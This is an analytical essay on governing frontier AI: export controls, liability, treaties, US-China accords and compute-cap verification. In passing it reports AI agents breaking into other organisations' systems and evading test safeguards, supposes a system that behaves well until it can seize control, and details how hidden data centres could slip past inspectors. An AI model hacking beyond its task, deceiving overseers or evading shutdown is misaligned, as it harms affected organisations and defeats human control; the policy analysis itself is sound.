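Export controls on chips come closer to giving a government power over training, though only in other countries. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China chips above certain performance levels. A developer without enough of these chips can train the largest models only slowly, or not at all.

The government loosened this policy in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None of these chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

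An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would perform about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, and about 29,000 chips would together reach 10²⁶, the threshold in the American state laws. If all of Tencent's approved chips were H200s, they could reach the threshold in about 20 days.

Until recently a Chinese developer could also avoid the controls by renting chips abroad. A data-centre company in Malaysia, for example, could buy the chips legally, and engineers in China could log in and train their model on them. No licence was necessary because the chips never entered China. Commerce's interim rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this kind of remote access. A week later Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of firms that need a licence to receive American technology. One of them was Megaspeed,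 a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips.

The rental rule will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipping, because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a shell company. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, but a chip's location does not show who is using it. A later administration could also easily reverse the rule. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that some members of Congress want to attach to the annual defence budget law, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

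The main purpose of the export controls on chips is competitive and military. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The controls can also make people safer as a side effect. If fewer companies can train the most capable models, fewer can make a catastrophic mistake, and governments have fewer to supervise. Officials can also count chips, unlike algorithms, because chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers.

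But the controls do not restrict American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic faced no limit on the chips they could buy when their agents broke into other organisations' systems. A control designed for safety would depend on the precautions a buyer takes, wherever it is based. The H200 approvals are also hard to explain on safety grounds, since the government did not make them depend on how Tencent tests its models. Supporters reply that a lead gives American companies time to be careful, but this improves safety only if they use the time that way, and a company that expects the lead to shrink has a reason to hurry. Chinese developers short of chips also have a reason to find training methods that need less compute, which would make compute thresholds less useful everywhere.

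### Why damages deter poorly

Liability has an advantage over all these powers because no official needs to notice the danger in time. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes will look for the danger itself. This incentive fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, which the economist Steven Shavell named the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans to release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removes the risk would cost far less than the expected harm to society, but the company would lose money by buying it. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the prospect of paying damages would not deter the company at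 all.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes harm that could have been much worse. For example, if an agent disobeyed its developer and emptied a few bank accounts, the court would also make the developer pay for the risk it took that such an agent would do something irreversible. The court would not have to find that the developer acted maliciously or recklessly.

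In the example above, damages leave $9.9 billion of the expected harm uncovered. If the model also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, a court would award punitive damages of 9.9 ÷ 0.1, or $99 billion, after that accident. The developer would then expect to pay for the whole risk and would buy the safeguard. But if the chance were one in twenty, the award would be $198 billion, more than the company is worth. Weil therefore combines the proposal with compulsory insurance, so that an insurer would examine the model and set a premium before the model is released.

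The calculation would require a court to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and experts who have studied AI for decades disagree about that chance by orders of magnitude. Weil can answer that a rough estimate is better than the present one, which is in effect zero. But insurers face the same uncertainty and may refuse to offer cover, in which case a compulsory insurance rule would amount to a ban.

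American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. The punitive awards Weil proposes could be thousands of times the compensation and would be based on harm to nearly everyone outside the case. An earlier decision, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), did allow a court to consider harm that a company's conduct might have caused, and a statute authorising such awards would help, but it is doubtful that the present Court would accept them.

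The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening before a catastrophe, so that a court has something to punish. A system that behaved well until it could take control permanently would cause no such accident. If any small accident could bankrupt a company, its managers would have a strong reason to hide it, so the proposal would work only alongside strict reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers.

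The EU has taken a more conventional approach to liability. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove that a company's fault led to the harm an AI system caused. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims must prove that defective software harmed them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also removes member states' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability at €70 million or more.

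This is a considerable improvement for ordinary accidents, but it does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because victims can recover only compensation. A developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded that defence. A developer would probably use this defence after an unprecedented loss of control.

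## What governments have agreed with each other

A government's powers over an AI model mostly stop at its borders, but a virus designed with the model's help would spread beyond them. Yet states have made few binding agreements about AI. The Council of Europe's treaty, the first written specifically for AI, is not yet in force. Older weapons treaties and a general duty not to harm other countries already bind most of the world, although neither was developed with AI in mind. The other agreements, including everything the United States and China have agreed about AI, are political promises that no court can enforce.

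### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on AI is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state that joins must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce AI's risks to them, taking account of how severe and likely the harm is. According to the text in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), these measures must, where appropriate, require testing before a system is first used. States must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium.

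The convention does not mention extinction or mass death. Its clearest contribution is on concentration of power, which the American definitions of catastrophic risk leave out. Article 5 requires states to try to prevent anyone from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges. This rule is weak against a government determined to keep power, because that government would have to enforce it against itself.

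States can apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply them directly, the EU does so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Since the convention does not specify which measures are appropriate, a state might argue that voluntary guidelines are enough.

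The convention does not cover national defence, so it does nothing about military escalation. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal critique, calls this a "blanket exemption". According to SecurityWeek, Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, said the convention's wording is so broad and full of caveats that it raises serious questions about effective enforcement.

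The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably cover a test in which an agent escaped and broke into a hospital's network, but lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act would.

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months after the fifth (Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no new ratification in early November.

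The EU's ratification does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. EU governments also decided that only the Union should become a party, because the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026). The three ratifications must therefore come from the 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members that are outside the EU, and one more state from anywhere must also ratify. Fifteen of the 19 have signed, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

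If the convention takes effect, states will mostly monitor their own compliance. Each must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend changes and help to settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and can't impose fines. EU governments have told the European Commission not to discuss national-security AI at the conference. Little would change for developers in the EU, because the AI Act already implements the convention. The convention would matter more in Britain, which has no frontier AI statute and would have to show what it was doing instead.

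### Weapons treaties and Resolution 1540

Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Both ban developing these weapons by any method, so a government that used AI to design a nerve agent for its army would violate the chemical convention. Both also require states to stop people on their territory from making the weapons.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member without ratification. It requires states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as well as any help with those attempts. States must also control materials, equipment and technology usable for making such weapons.

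None of this clearly requires a state to regulate a developer whose model could help a terrorist. A model is neither a pathogen nor a chemical, and it has many peaceful uses. Still, Article IV of the biological convention requires states to take any necessary measures to "prevent" the development of biological weapons. A state that knew a model gave novices real help with a virus, and let anyone download the model, would struggle to show that it had taken those measures. Resolution 1540 supports a stronger argument, because the technology it covers includes anything on a country's own export-control list. A government that listed the weights of a dangerous model would therefore have to control them under the resolution, though each government decides what goes on its list.

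Compliance is also hard to check. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to chemical plants to look for chemicals. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had made a drug-discovery model seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. An inspector looking for chemicals would not have detected this work, because the researchers made none of the molecules.

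The biological convention has no inspectors. Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, but this was only a proposal. A Security Council committee reviews what states report about their own laws under Resolution 1540, but it can't punish them for doing too little.

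### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

Customary international law consists of rules that states follow because they consider themselves legally bound, even without a treaty. One of these rules requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm in other countries. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged land in the United States. Because the rule requires only reasonable care, a state that has taken every sensible precaution isn't responsible for an accident.

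The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in draft articles in 2001. The articles are the fullest statement of what the duty involves, though they are not a treaty. They count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk, which fits AI catastrophe well. Under the articles, a state should require authorisation and a risk assessment for a hazardous activity, and warn the countries it might harm.

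If an American company released a model and a terrorist group used it to start a pandemic in Asia, whether the United States had broken its duty would depend largely on what it knew and what it could have done. The United States would find it hard to plead ignorance if the developer had reported the danger to California, because international law treats a state government as part of its country. The government also could not easily claim that it lacked the means to act, since it took two of Anthropic's models off the market within a day in June 2026.

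The American government's best defence would be that it had not fallen below an accepted standard of care, because hardly any country requires a developer to get permission before training a dangerous model. This defence will weaken if more countries adopt rules like the EU's. The government could also point to the state laws and the White House accord, although the accord is weak evidence of care because companies may break it without penalty.

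The duty covers some risks from AI more clearly than others. The Commission's articles cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences, which would include a pandemic or a long power failure but probably not a slow loss of human influence. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty applies to cyberattacks. Under the voluntary UN norms for cyberspace, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks, and Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to make this a binding rule.

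Australia already has a possible complaint against the United States. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A claim would probably fail unless Australia could show that the intrusion caused serious harm and that American officials had reason to expect it. If it happens again, those officials will find it harder to argue that they had no reason to expect it.

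Even a country with a good case might have nowhere to take it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. Each can also veto Security Council action. The injured country could retaliate, for example by suspending some of its trade obligations, but few countries are in a position to do that to either of them.

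### Summit declarations and other voluntary texts

| Text | Who joined | What they said they would do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The G7; companies may follow it | Asks developers to test models, reduce risks and report incidents | Companies answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Identify shared risks and develop policies to match | Nobody |
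| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Work out together when a model's risks become severe | Nobody |
| Network of government testing institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries, including the US and Britain, and the EU | Compare methods and test models jointly | The members themselves |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the US or Britain | Make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | Nobody |
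| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China | Widen access to AI and share its benefits | Nobody |

Governments paid less attention to catastrophic risk over successive AI summits. At Bletchley they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul ministers named two examples of severe risk: models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. They planned to develop proposals for common risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and Britain refused to sign it, partly because it did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

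The United States joined the New Delhi declaration, which says much more about economic benefits than about extreme risks. Whether countries agree probably depends more on changes of government and the race between companies than on how much a declaration says about extreme risks. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley, where such risks were the main subject.

Follow-up has focused more on companies than on governments. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 published frameworks by the end of 2025. That is a better record than many voluntary promises have, but publication is also the easiest kind of promise to check. Promises about particular models have been harder to assess. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had not yet given Britain's institute access to models before release, despite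 an understanding reached at Bletchley. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google replied that it had honoured its commitments.

Outsiders can compare companies by their answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, doesn't verify those answers. The testing institutes can examine models themselves, but their network can't require a developer to cooperate. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in late 2025.

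The UN's new bodies are also advisory. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet to discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel can describe risks but can't tell governments what to do about them. Even so, the United States voted against appointing its members. The panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and loss of human control, on 21 September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked AI companies and testing institutes to share their expertise with the panel, which can't require them to.

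### The United States and China

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not legally binding, and neither country can easily check what happens in the other's command centres. It also covers only the final decision. An AI system could still misread satellite images and warn of incoming missiles, leaving a president a few minutes to decide how to respond, based mostly on that false warning.

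Little further cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Both governments then said they would start a dialogue on AI. Bessent described a narrower aim, a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups.

At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the same two steps. The ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

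The texts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The ministry kept "artificial intelligence" in its own account.

A bigger problem is that neither the U.S. nor China has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call.

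After the OpenAI hacks, Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted there, thought American AI agents might get into Chinese infrastructure by accident and Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick call through the channel could prevent retaliation, but only if the caller knew what the agents had done. OpenAI's researchers did not know about the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening, so an American official might have had nothing useful to say.

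Most of what is publicly known about the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 comes from Bessent. He described it in three ways in one CNBC interview, quoted by Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

These are different rules. The first would require a person to take part each time a drone chose which truck to attack. The second would allow the drone to choose alone if the attack was not "major". Under the third, an officer could launch a large operation in the morning and let AI choose all its targets for the rest of the day.

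Trump gave a vaguer account, saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He gave no details of the guardrails or the regulations.

The Chinese account in Global Times includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but does not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the official Chinese summary also promised closer cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own summary. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but neither government had published a text that the other could hold it to.

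TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained what makes an action major, how much a human must do to be involved, or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves every target that software suggests, one every few seconds, is involved in some sense. Both armies also have reasons to automate. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

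### The call for control of frontier models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN in New York. The text refers to AI systems that have got around test safeguards and broken into real-world systems. It calls for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation from companies, and for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents from governments. It also calls on UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

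Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call gives nobody inspection rights. It is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

The launch list has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister had both signed. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates are on the list, but the United States, China, Britain and France are not. Eight of the 20 countries are in the EU, which already requires developers to evaluate their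 models if they are among the most capable. The other twelve could make testing mandatory domestically without waiting for the UN.

The United States objects to global governance itself. Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, as The Irish Times reported. Trump argues that America leads China by at least a year and has no reason to share control with countries that are behind. Bessent also argues on safety grounds that Chinese models are already being used in attacks and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead.

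On this view the channel with China is acceptable because it leaves each government in charge of its own companies. Better American models may well help defend against foreign attackers, but they help less when the attacker is an American company's own agent, as it was at Hugging Face.

China did not join the call either, but it wants rules made through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should quickly agree on a "consensus-based global governance framework". He accused unnamed countries of forming exclusive technology groups and forcing others to pick sides, a reference to an American-led effort to make chip supply chains less dependent on China. China has a vote and many friendly governments in the UN, which it lacks in groups led by Washington. Requiring consensus would also let any member, including China, block a proposal for outside inspectors.

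The call's supporters are mostly middle powers, countries with some influence but few or no frontier developers of their own. They fear that a handful of companies, or two governments, will make decisions whose consequences everyone must bear. Guterres supports them and calls runaway AI one of three existential threats, alongside climate change and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He argues that countries must cooperate globally to prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

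Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that the UN consider a framework convention on AI, like the one it has on climate change. States would first agree on general aims and negotiate the difficult obligations later. This approach lets reluctant countries join early, but it is slow. The UN opened its climate convention for signature in 1992, and the first binding emissions limits, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect in 2005. On the same timetable, an AI convention opened in 2027 would produce its first binding limits in 2040.

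## The case for and against a treaty limiting superintelligence

No government has agreed to limit how capable an AI system may become, but campaigners, researchers and AI company employees have proposed ways to do it. Most want to prevent or delay "superintelligence". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines this as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public petition, describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" such tasks. The petition's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers only to "most" tasks, which would include a system that outperformed every scientist and programmer but was poor at comforting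 a child. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so American officials could read a ban that didn't define the term as covering every chatbot.

### Four kinds of proposal

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a petition for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and strong public support. By November more than 50,000 people had signed, according to AI Safety Newsletter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a demand for a global ban, while another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only calls for adequate safety measures. The petition does not specify who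 would judge whether scientists agree.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty around a cap on training computation. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk duties and a hundredth of the American states' threshold. Some models that anyone could download in 2025 were trained with more computation than the cap allows, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead an executive council. The limits might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems (making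 AI pursue the goals people intend).

Red lines prohibit particular abilities or uses, however much computation the model took to train. In September 2025 the *Global call for AI red lines* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. It did not specify which ones, and by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any.

An American bill suggests what a treaty's limits might look like. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists the warning signs that would make a system illegal, which include evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions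 of itself. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the ban would be permanent. The bill would also freeze development of systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department could review them, and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries.

A coordinated slowdown would let AI development continue at an agreed pace. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for such a slowdown. The Decoder points out that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed it, according to figures reprinted in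 TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed parts of the letter but accused it of "softpedaling" the danger.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour before crossing the first limit, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

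OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so better models score lower. But perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts this and says that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

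### The argument for a ban

1. Developers may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control it.
3. National rules alone cannot stop the race to build it.
4. Governments can verify that others are keeping a treaty.
5. The benefits of a treaty exceed its costs.

A short summary on Improve the News gives the opposing view that the case for a pause rests on "stacked premises". If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Supporters can answer that they don't need to be sure of the first two, because even a modest chance of an uncontrollable superintelligence is a reason to act. They need more confidence in the last three, since a treaty that failed would impose burdens without any benefit.

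Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. These are guesses about something nobody has done, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. They think governments should wait until they know what they are regulating. But the uncertainty is also a reason to start early, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains the next one.

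The argument that nobody can control superintelligence starts from the fact that developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, and cannot fully explain the result. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, says in Persuasion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that people currently understand about 3% of what happens inside a model. OpenAI now says that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded human understanding.

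One argument against a treaty is that AI might itself work out how to make superintelligence safe. If systems slightly better than today's could do decades of alignment research in a year, a ban would stop anyone from building them. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to do this research, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough. The same systems could probably also speed up the race, since the skills needed for alignment research overlap with those needed to build more capable models.

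Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced.

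If superintelligence would kill its own makers, a country gains nothing by building it first. Miotti says no country has an interest in anyone building it, including itself. If every government believed this, each could ban superintelligence at home, and a treaty would hardly be necessary. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls for every country to license AI development and halt recursive self-improvement domestically. The best argument that a treaty is still needed is that governments disagree about the danger, so the least worried one can pressure the others to keep up. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, but it has since cited the cost of pausing alone as a reason for common standards.

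Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In the United States, the Senate can approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but only the president can conclude one, and Trump opposes global governance of AI. Voters seem more open to limits. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, though this does not show how many would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

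### What inspectors could check

Verification is difficult because nobody has a test for superintelligence, which does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a direct ban on dangerous AI as currently intractable because people understand the dangers too poorly. It instead proposes checking that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors would have to monitor known data centres, track new chips and find hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the inspectors could come from a national or an international agency. MIRI's draft supports separate checks by the United States and China because neither trusts the other.

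Known data centres are the easiest to monitor. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure power use and network traffic. They could also ask a developer for its training data and for copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training. They could then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training and check that it produced nearly the same weights. If the declared work accounted for only half of the operations the chips performed, the developer would have to explain the rest.

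Some controls work through the hardware. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, while chips that answer users' questions need to communicate much less. Slow connections between groups of chips would therefore let a company run an existing model but make it hard to train a new one. Chips could also require a new licence code after a set number of operations, so that a stolen chip would eventually stop working. But researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, and an expert who had a chip for long enough might disable its licence check.

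Reinforcement learning is harder to police. Much of it consists of a model generating answers, as it also does for paying customers, so inspectors would have to check whether anyone was using those answers to change the weights. A cap on training would not cover computation at run time. MIRI's draft focuses on training, and its drafters accept that controls on everyday use would be more invasive. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, they could cut off its power.

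Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all leading processors. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre, though thieves could still take some in transit. *How to Catch a GPU* considers secret factories infeasible for now, because chipmaking is so complex and needs such large plants. China has its own chipmakers, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

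Finding existing chips is the weakest part of the scheme. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Investigators could probably identify the companies that own many of the rest, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million might still be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's search for the largest sites located only 15% of the total.

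Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits on 2,000 square metres, but it usually needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. In one trial, a computer program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Small data centres are also hard to find in electricity records, because one that draws a megawatt looks much like other businesses. A site with its own generators may not appear in a utility's records at all.

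The last two columns below show how long a hidden site would take to reach MIRI's cap and the higher cap of 10²⁷ that Miotti and Aguirre both propose, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Power | What someone outside would see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 10 months | About 800 years |
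| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that would be difficult to conceal | 7 hours | About 10 months |

A site that satellites would probably miss could exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The resulting model would not be a superintelligence, since 10²⁴ FLOP is only about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. A low cap therefore leaves a margin between the models a violator could train in secret and those likely to be dangerous. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to verify but leaves a smaller margin, because it allows models larger than any in the lowest frontier tier of the American statutes.

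*How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out that a determined government could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, for example underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. In a year, 10,000 of these chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a model above the American threshold. Spies and whistleblowers might reveal such a site, but an American engineer can talk to a journalist far more safely than a Chinese engineer can. American officials would therefore worry that the treaty constrained their country more than China.

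### How progress erodes a cap

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would then take 10²² in about 4.2 years, and developers could train it without approval. Training it on the 16 chips that anyone may own would take 18 days, compared with about five years today. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, at the upper end of published estimates, the same hundredfold reduction would take little more than a year.

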